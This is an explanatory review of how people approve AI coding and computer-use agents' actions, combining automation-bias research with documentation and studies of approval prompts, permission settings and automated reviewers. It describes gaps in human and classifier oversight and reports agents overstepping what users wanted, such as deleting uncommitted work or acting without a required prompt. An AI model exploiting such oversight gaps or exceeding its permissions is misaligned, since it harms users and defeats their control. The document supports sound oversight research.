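In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why checking a machine can be harder than doing its job. A company automates a task because the computer does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer does it properly. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operator's skill also fades from lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

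Bainbridge also argued that it is "impossible" to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Her evidence was Norman Mackworth's work from the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps, which occurred twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. Attention therefore dropped quickly and then levelled off, but people still caught most of the double steps, so the results don't support a claim as strong as Bainbridge's.

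Making people do something at regular intervals doesn't reliably keep them attentive. Bainbridge notes that operators were once made to keep a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "Yes" takes even less attention than copying a number.

*Human control of AI systems* describes a related difficulty, the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator with little or no situation awareness is slow to identify a problem or unable to respond to it properly. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system immediately doesn't have that time.

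In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control from an automated car. After a non-urgent request to take the wheel, the median driver took about 4.6 seconds if they had been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading a magazine. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. Understanding the situation may well take longer than resuming control.

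Automation can reduce people's awareness even when they have seen the same facts. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer. Full automation reduced their comprehension of the situation but not their perception of it, which Endsley and Kiris attribute to a shift from active to passive processing. Olson describes a similar loss among pilots. When a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, the pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot.

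Editing a proposal may keep people better informed than just accepting it. Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, compared ways of helping pilots avoid other aircraft. Letting pilots revise the computer's suggestion reduced their workload without the usual loss of awareness. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, already lets developers give approvers the choice to approve, edit or reject each tool call, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*.

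### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, brought together two lines of research on people who rely too much on machines. Complacency is checking the automation too little, typically because other work competes for the person's attention. Automation bias is relying on the machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both largely to where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice or instructions alone don't remove them.

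Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic complacency experiment (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to catch the engine faults it missed. They caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. People with no other task caught nearly all of them. The gauges were the same throughout, so the low detection rates reflect how people used the display rather than missing information.

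For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid 65% of the time.

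This closely resembles an approval prompt that shows both a command and the agent's description of it. The command is like the gauge, because it is exactly what the harness will run, and the description is like the aid. An approver who reads "Restore the project to a clean state" and skips the command below it is relying on the aid. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a simple gauge, while many approvers can't read shell commands and have to rely on the description.

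### Why people miss rare faults more often

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. When half the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When one image in ten did, they missed 16%, and when one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. They missed more because they had learned that most images contained no tool, not because the images were harder.

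This effect occurs because, after many images with no target, people stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they dismiss doubtful cases. Requiring stronger evidence can be sensible. As in the hard reset example, always approving can be an uninformed developer's best policy if the harm is rare enough. As harm becomes rarer, approving doubtful requests makes more sense, and a larger share of the harmful requests gets through.

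Some of the misses are motor slips by people who have got used to giving the same response. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the extra misses largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, many remained. An undo button may therefore help a developer who clicks yes and immediately regrets it, provided the action is briefly delayed, but it won't help one who never saw the problem.

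One remedy is to add artificial faults so that faults are less rare. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted prompt, a harmless test request made to look dangerous, could also make users lose trust in their agent if they take it for a real mistake by the agent.

These findings suggest that as AI agents improve and bad requests become rarer, approvers will catch a smaller share of them. Total harm may still fall because there are fewer bad requests to miss, but an approver's catch rate with one agent is a poor guide to their catch rate with a better one.

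### From cockpits to AI agents

Most of this evidence comes from people who know far more about their machines than the typical agent user does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the oversight of air traffic control, where controllers are licensed and supervised, unlike a person who uses an agent to sort their inbox. Controllers know traffic patterns, aircraft and their own airspace in depth, and can override the automation immediately. Their supervisors monitor workload and move work between controllers.

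Untrained users probably miss more bad proposals than trained pilots do, but this is not certain, because users have one big advantage. An agent that needs consent waits for it, while an aircraft keeps moving as the pilot thinks. Time pressure made the pilots considerably worse, and an agent user is often free to spend ten minutes investigating. Users may not take that time, however. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said that they skip or give up on the reasoning their agents display, because it takes too much time or there is too much of it.

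The systems being supervised also differ. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Sheridan's framework was designed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. An aircraft is at a definite altitude, and a researcher can list most of what a pilot needs to know during a descent. An AI agent might affect any file, account or person its tools can reach, so nobody can write a complete list of SAGAT questions in advance.

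Laboratory studies often avoid this difficulty by giving participants the standard to check against. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes six studies in which people responded to a machine's proposals. In one, participants received constraints for a drone mission and then looked for violations. Users of AI agents have such constraints only if they think to state them, as the user who asked for "summary totals only" did.

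Agent users often write the task themselves, whereas pilots receive their clearance from someone else. This should help users detect goal conflicts, since a person who asked for an email to the auditor can tell at once that an email to a competitor is wrong. It should help much less with implementation conflicts, which pilots were worst at detecting. A user can know they asked for a bug fix without knowing what a hard reset will do to their other files.

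Unlike cockpit automation, AI agents can also discuss the task. Olson describes an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had clearance to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which in the computer's database was a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost all the way around among mountains. The computer couldn't ask whether they meant to fly away from their destination. A modern agent can ask that sort of question and explain its own request, but the approver then relies on the agent's account of its own action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if the person can see into the loop independently. None of the aviation experiments tested pilots with a machine that could argue fluently for its own mistakes.

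Findings that depend on ordinary limits of attention should carry over best to approving agent actions. People are likely to overlook side effects they weren't expecting, to check less when they have other work, and to miss a larger share of bad requests when bad requests are rare. Researchers have found these effects in different tasks, and some of them in both experts and beginners, so they probably apply to approval prompts too.

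The 33%, 41% and 30% figures come from particular gauges and images, so they are poor estimates of how often a developer would approve a destructive command. The finding about distrust still needs to be tested on agent approvals, and so does the idea that people who can answer awareness questions are better at refusing bad requests. Mackworth's half-hour may not apply at all, because his watchers had to notice a faint signal on a dial, while an approval prompt stops the work until someone answers. The approver will almost certainly notice the prompt, but may still miss what is wrong with the request.

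## What do coding and computer-use agents show at the moment of approval?

Claude Code has the best-documented approval prompt, which shows the agent's description, the command, the possible answers and little else. The documented example doesn't list the files the command will affect, the steps that led to it or any limits the user set earlier. OpenAI explains in detail when Codex stops to ask for approval, but says much less about what the approver sees.

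### Asking by kind of action or by location

Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user for approval based on the type of action. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic lists most file edits, shell commands and network access as triggers.

Whether Codex asks for approval depends mainly on where an action takes place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (26 May 2026 version) explains that Codex by default edits files and runs commands inside the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders) without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on what a program can access, enforces this boundary.

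Most of a Codex agent's actions therefore never reach an approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. A person approving by hand would have answered prompts for the other 720.

A file's location is a poor guide to whether a change to it can be reversed. Codex makes the folder that holds Git's history read-only, so it would probably have to ask before running a hard reset, which writes to that folder. But it can overwrite or delete ordinary files in the workspace without asking, including files with a day's uncommitted edits. OpenAI recommends these defaults for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders, presumably because Git can restore committed work.

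Claude Code's "accept edits" mode has a similar weakness. Besides editing files, the agent can delete them with `rm` in most of the working folder without asking for approval. A developer who judged the mode by its name might not expect that.

Codex used to offer an "untrusted" policy, which let only known-safe read operations run automatically and asked for approval for other commands. OpenAI's May documentation gave destructive Git operations as an example of what required approval. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a third-party guide from August, reports that version 0.149.0 removed this policy. By 3 September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") listed three modes for Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app: ask for approval, automated review and full access.

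When Codex is connected to outside apps, it always prompts for approval before calling a tool that the tool's developer has labeled destructive. If the developer forgets the label, the approver may never get a prompt.

### What appears on the screen

The table compares four kinds of prompt. The evidence for Cursor is a user's undated feature request, *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, which quotes part of a prompt. "Unknown" means the cited documents don't settle the point.

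| | Claude Code, manual mode | Codex, "Ask for approval" | Codex, computer use | Cursor, terminal commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | 31 October and 24 November 2026 | 26 May and 3 September 2026 | 22 May 2026 | Undated |
| What triggers a prompt | Most file edits, shell commands and network access | Leaving the workspace, using the internet, or a tool labelled destructive | Each new app, and sometimes a sensitive or disruptive action | A command outside the user's list of allowed commands |
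| Exact arguments | Yes, for shell commands | Unknown | Names the app; unknown for single actions | Yes, in the quoted example |
| Agent's description | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the quoted reason |
| Destination | Only if the command contains it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Current state of affected data | Not in the documented example | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earlier steps | Not in the documented example | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
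| User's original restriction | Not in the documented example | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether the action is reversible | Not in the documented example | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An approver may be able to find some of the missing facts elsewhere. For instance, a Claude Code user can scroll up to see earlier steps in the session. The table covers only what the prompt itself shows, which is all a hurried approver is likely to look at.

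A command that uploads code may name the repository (a project's online store of files) without showing whether it is public. The approver then can't tell from the command whether they are authorizing a routine upload that only colleagues can read or a leak that anyone can read.

The Cursor prompt shows why an explanation on the screen may not help. The user had asked the agent to check the load on a server, and the prompt gave the reason as "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50". That explains why the harness stopped but not what the command was for. The user suggested "Checking server load as you requested" instead, which would be friendlier, but approvers might rely on that description instead of reading the command, so the prompt should show both.

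Codex similarly lets users write a rule that forces an approval prompt for certain commands, and attach a justification. OpenAI's sample justification, "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval", restates the rule (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project), but the field could hold advice about what to check before approving.

### Commands, clicks and live viewing

An approval prompt can show a shell command in full and a file change as a diff. Computer-use agents, which operate apps and websites through the screen, are harder to supervise this way because their actions include clicks. The arguments of a click may be just a pair of coordinates. An approver would also need to see the page to know whether the click sends an email or saves a draft, and the page can change before the click.

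One solution is to request approval for something larger than a click. Codex asks before it uses each new app, and the screenshot in OpenAI's *Computer Use* shows a request to use Calculator. That is probably enough context for Calculator, but a request to use a mail app is much less informative, because the user would be approving the same app whether the agent is going to read one message or send report.csv to the auditor. Codex may ask again before a "sensitive or disruptive" action, but the user can't count on it.

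Showing the literal command has limits too, because its effect can depend on something outside it. `python fix.py` runs whatever is in `fix.py`, which the agent may have written earlier. `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder `VAR` refers to, which the approval prompt may not show. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks this kind of deletion if it can't find the variable's value in the conversation. The agent can then retry with the path written out, and the same rule would help human approvers.

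Wildcards, which stand for any matching file name, can also cause problems. In a `find` command, which searches for files, an unquoted wildcard could expand into an option such as `-delete`. Claude Code therefore asks for approval in such cases, even though `find` normally runs without a prompt. It also asks when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Unfortunately, people then have to judge the commands that were too hard for the software to analyse.

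Live viewing can provide context that an approval prompt lacks. Someone watching the agent's screen sees the page, the recipient and the attachment before the agent clicks, and with some agents can take over the mouse. This helps only while someone is watching, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that users can direct Codex from a phone while the Mac's screen is off and locked, so nobody could watch the work on the Mac itself. Codex can't operate Terminal apps, its own app or the system's administrator prompts, which should at least make it harder for the agent to approve its own requests.

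Claude Code users can also intervene without taking over from the agent by adding a rule that forbids an action. They can do this while the agent is working, and the rule applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the software held a new rule until the agent finished its turn. A new rule still can't stop a command that is already running.

### Answers that do more than approve one action

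Users often approve more than the pending request when they click "yes". When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can accept it and switch to automated review, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or ask for more planning. By making the first choice, the user both approves the plan and decides who will check the commands that carry it out. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, that choice also turns off further prompts for the session.

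Users can edit the plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds. They can add a missing restriction, such as "don't discard uncommitted edits", but the harness doesn't enforce these plain-language instructions.

A keystroke meant to change modes can also count as an approval. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but while a plan is awaiting approval, it approves the plan. In versions before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a proposed file edit discarded the comment and approved such edits for the rest of the session, so a log would record an approval from a person who was trying to explain a concern.

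According to Anthropic, when a developer approves an action in Claude Code and adds a comment, the action runs before the comment is sent to the model. If the developer approves a hard reset and adds "but keep my changes to the parser", those changes are gone by the time the model receives the comment. To set a condition, the developer has to refuse the action and include the condition in the refusal.

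"Always allow" options extend an approval to actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. Claude Code offers to stop asking only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If a developer chooses this option for `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is read-only. The prompt shows the commands a rule would allow, but not their effects. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and an agent with permission to edit files may be able to rewrite that script.

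For computer use, the unit of approval is again larger. Codex users can choose "Always allow" for an app and remove that permission later in the settings. ChatGPT's browser feature has saved approvals for individual websites, and OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* also describes approvals that allow a capability, such as uploading or downloading files, on all websites. A person who approves uploads on all websites does so before knowing which file will be sent or who will receive it. In the invoice example, they wouldn't even know there was an attachment.

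### How people set their permissions

Many Claude Code users have allowed so much in advance that they see few permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

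Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter (a program that runs code, such as Python). Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive, because a Python script can run `git reset --hard` and the harness would detect only a permitted Python command. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically anything. In the second, about 24% of active users did.

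Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals.

Some of the 25% of sessions that bypassed checks may have run in isolated containers or virtual machines, which keep an agent's mistakes away from the user's own files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing checks only in such environments, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions used them. It published the figures in a post arguing for automated review, so it had a reason to emphasise how little manual approval protects people. Still, the figures are direct counts of settings and sessions, which makes them better evidence than users' own accounts of how carefully they review commands.

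Old rules can also let commands run unchecked when a user later wants to be more careful. Claude Code ignores very broad rules during automated review, then restores them when the user leaves that mode. Suppose a developer once allowed all Python commands and now switches to manual mode to review a delicate change to a live database personally, as Anthropic recommends. The old rule applies again, so the agent's Python scripts run without either the automated reviewer or the developer checking them.

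### A walkthrough of five commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested how permissions worked in practice in five agents between late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through its menus for permission settings. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then asked them to do tasks that needed this access, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had actually lost it.

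The ChatGPT chatbot asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or approve in advance. In agent mode, they found no permission settings and no opportunity to approve or refuse an action. The agent freely did things in its remote browser that required permission in the chatbot, such as accessing Gmail. A person's knowledge of an action therefore depended on which mode they had picked, even within the same account.

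The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. This self-report is weak evidence about the cause, but the log and the repetitions are strong evidence that the setting didn't guarantee a prompt. A draft is fairly harmless because nobody receives it, but a user who relied on the setting would have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that nothing had happened.

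Claude Cowork's request to delete files gave approvers wrong information about how long the permission would last. Its warning implied that the permission would end with the task. A new task did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the app's history and still had it when the researchers reopened that task. The only ways they found to revoke the permission permanently were to use operating-system settings, where available, or uninstall the app.

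Automated review was more explicit in Codex, where it had its own setting and was off by default. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't leave shell commands to automated review while personally approving emails.

Michael and Roesner conclude that the commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or giving them little control or transparency. Of the 21 permission systems they also examined, mostly from research papers, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Most of the commercial agents did better on that point, despite the trouble with Cowork. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found a mismatch between the permission a user selects during an interaction and the broader one that takes effect.

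The walkthrough covers products from only two companies, and several of those products have changed since. All are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner had to infer the internal rules from behaviour, and a model that makes permission decisions may not behave the same way twice. They also tested the settings on their own instead of observing ordinary users, so their results don't show how often people misunderstand a prompt.

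### The automated reviewer often gets more context

The biggest change is that Claude products now ask people for approval much less often. Automated review began as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. By 24 November, it was the built-in default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations can turn it off, and sessions configured for US health-privacy law start in manual mode. In Codex, automated review is still optional, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that requests to use an app still go to the user.

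These reviewers receive several of the facts missing from the human prompt in the table. Claude Code's reviewer gets the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier tool calls, so it can examine the code the agent wrote into fix.py before `python fix.py` runs. It also gets the file status before a hard reset, and Claude Code checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Codex's reviewer gets a condensed transcript with the exact request and relevant tool outputs. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from Claude Code's reviewer so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it directly.

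The software can evidently collect this information at the moment of approval. Showing it to a person would take more design work, because people can't read a transcript in a second. But they could quickly read a line such as "this folder has uncommitted changes", and Claude Code already runs the check that would produce it.

The reviewer also takes account of restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time. In a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message containing the restriction, so the reviewer can no longer apply it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a standing rule that forbids the action.

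Automated review can require more specific consent than an approval prompt does. If it blocks a forced push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project, the user has to name the branch when giving permission, because "you can force-push" alone doesn't clear the block. In manual mode, a "yes" is enough, even from someone who hasn't noticed which branch the command affects.

Some requests still go to a person under automated review. Standing rules can force a prompt, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks context about the user's infrastructure. The user may well have that context, but a user who has been away for an hour while the agent worked probably knows less about how it arrived at the request than one who has been approving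 each step.

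## How much of an approval request do people take in?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had given a figure of 93% in an earlier post. The company doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the rise could come from better agents, less attentive users or a different sample. It thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

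The approval rate can't show how much each of these contributes, because it mixes two other rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of actions that should be refused which the approver allows. The legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions which the approver allows. If q is the share of requests that the approver should refuse, then:

Overall approval rate = (1 − q) × legitimate approval rate + q × unsafe approval rate

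Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A careful developer who refuses all dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones approves 97% overall. A developer who reads nothing and clicks "no" at random 3% of the time also approves 97%. The careful developer's unsafe approval rate is zero, and the random clicker's is 97%.

The overall refusal rate limits how many dangerous requests users could be refusing, but this matters only if such requests are common. Users refuse only 3% of requests, so if 10% were dangerous, they would be approving at least 70% of the dangerous ones. If fewer than 3% are dangerous, which seems likely for a good agent doing ordinary work, users could be refusing all of them or almost none.

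The prompts people see are also an unrepresentative sample of what agents do. Standing rules remove many routine requests, and some users stop answering prompts altogether. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. So the 97% figure leaves out many of the people who were most tired of approving requests.

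### Why people reject so many plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, possibly because a plan gives them more to disagree with. Wang and colleagues found that plans and diffs contain the most information of any approval display, while the usual prompt for a command, a single line of raw text, contains the least.

Plans may also be wrong more often. A plan is the agent's guess at what the user wants, and a vague request can lead to a bad guess, whereas users have little reason to object to a command that runs the tests. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Claude Code also offers "keep planning" as an answer, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts this as a rejection. If it does, many of the 39% may be requests for a small change.

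Independent logs also show people stepping in at the planning stage. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Tool calls that submit an agent's finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. This could be partly because the agent has to stop and wait at that point, so the user is looking at the screen and has something to respond to.

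The same developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of its turns, and after about 46% of turns they sent a message that corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. (A language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was such an objection.) People who care this much about the result can still pay little attention to the commands that produce it. This is reasonable for most coding work, since they can send bad code back, but not for a command like `git reset --hard`, because objecting afterwards doesn't restore the uncommitted edits.

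### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic measured the unsafe approval rate more directly by choosing the dangerous request itself. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

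Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer described in the previous section. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other cells of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

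| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table bears on a common proposal to keep a person as a backstop behind an automated reviewer, which is useful if the person catches what the reviewer misses. Here the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, while the classifier alone stopped 937. With a count as small as six, the true share could easily be twice as high, but even then the testers would have added very little.

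Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is what we would expect from the research on rare targets.

At least part of the decline from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between the testers in each group rather than the same people getting tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers were in each group. If the late swaps went mostly to people who happened to see a lot of prompts, those people may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

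Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so it is unclear whether about 14% of testers reliably refuse such commands and the rest never do, or whether every tester has a 14% chance of noticing one. In the first case, a company could identify its careful reviewers and send them the risky requests. That wouldn't work in the second case, because all reviewers would be equally likely to miss a dangerous command. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would distinguish the two cases, although it might also make testers suspicious.

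The published results don't include how often the testers refused harmless prompts either, so it is hard to say how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as ordinary Claude Code users do, they were roughly four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent. After 50 prompts, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, compared with the assumed 3% of harmless ones, so by then they were hardly distinguishing between them.

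### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers may have treated approval requests differently from people working on their own projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose. Somebody who knows that the environment exists only for a study could correctly decide that a destructive command there would destroy nothing of value. A project's owner also knows things a visitor doesn't, such as which folder holds a week of work. And paid testers may have wanted to finish quickly.

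It is also unclear how well the testers could read a shell command. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its post but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his programming blog. A professional tester may be an expert programmer or may mostly click through apps looking for faults.

Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was "clearly dangerous", whereas the hard reset and the invoice email in the earlier examples look ordinary. A tester who read and understood the prompt could see the danger, so the study mainly tested the uptake gap.

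The commands in the tester study may have been easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic improved the classifier between the two tests.

Anthropic published the study in the same post as its figures on permission settings, so it has the same commercial interest in both. It recorded the answers, which helps a little. But the post doesn't list the commands or describe the coding tasks, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Willison is convinced that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay safe, though he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

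The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for developers working on their own code. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

### Not read, not understood or not worried

Anthropic doesn't report why the testers who approved the dangerous command did so. They may not have read it, they may have read it without realizing what it would do, or they may have understood it and not cared because the files weren't theirs.

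The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People who don't read prompts might do better if they got fewer. Those who read a command without understanding it need a prompt that explains the command's effects in plain words. If most of the testers simply didn't care, the study is weak evidence about approval at work, and no change to the prompt would have raised their score by much.

The vendor could have learned a lot by asking testers, right after they approved the command, what it would have done. A tester who answered correctly would have understood the command and approved it anyway. Timing the approvals would help with the rest, since nobody can read and consider a long command in half a second.

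Reports of real accidents give some idea of how often flaws in the prompt itself contribute to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. Some reports evidently fall into both groups. One example is `python3 setup.py`. As with `python fix.py` in the previous section, the prompt doesn't show the code that will run.

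These counts don't show how often people fail to read a prompt that would have warned them. The reports come from users who had already lost something, and few people want to admit that they clicked past a warning. It is easier to complain that the prompt was unclear, which may also be true.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as much more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

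Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said that they fully understand how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One reason for the difference may be that interviewers can ask follow-up questions. The researchers didn't test anyone's understanding. The survey question was also about agents in general, so a respondent could honestly report full understanding without knowing what a hard reset does to uncommitted work.

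Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some presumably do different things on different days. Some said that they look for a specific detail, with 31.8% checking the file that the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title.

Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions. At least 22% of respondents must therefore have said this without also saying that they read the requests carefully. It isn't clear what they meant by close attention, and the gap shows how much these figures depend on the wording of the question.

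The answers about risky requests are the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never allow an agent to delete anything. Yet 86.4% of the testers in the experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, and survey respondents tend to describe themselves favorably. But both results could also be accurate, because a person has to notice that a request involves a deletion before giving it extra care, and someone who is skimming may not notice.

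Of the respondents, 33.6% admitted becoming less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approves requests without much thought because of a deadline. A third interviewee complained that approving something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent.

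The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and Reddit, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented. All the answers are self-reports, and respondents may have overstated how carefully they read because careful reading sounds more responsible. The 47.7% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to an average for all developers.

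### What they check instead

Developers have other ways to check an agent's work besides reading each request. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many reviewed the plan and then assumed the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and glanced over the agent's summary or the list of changes for anything strange.

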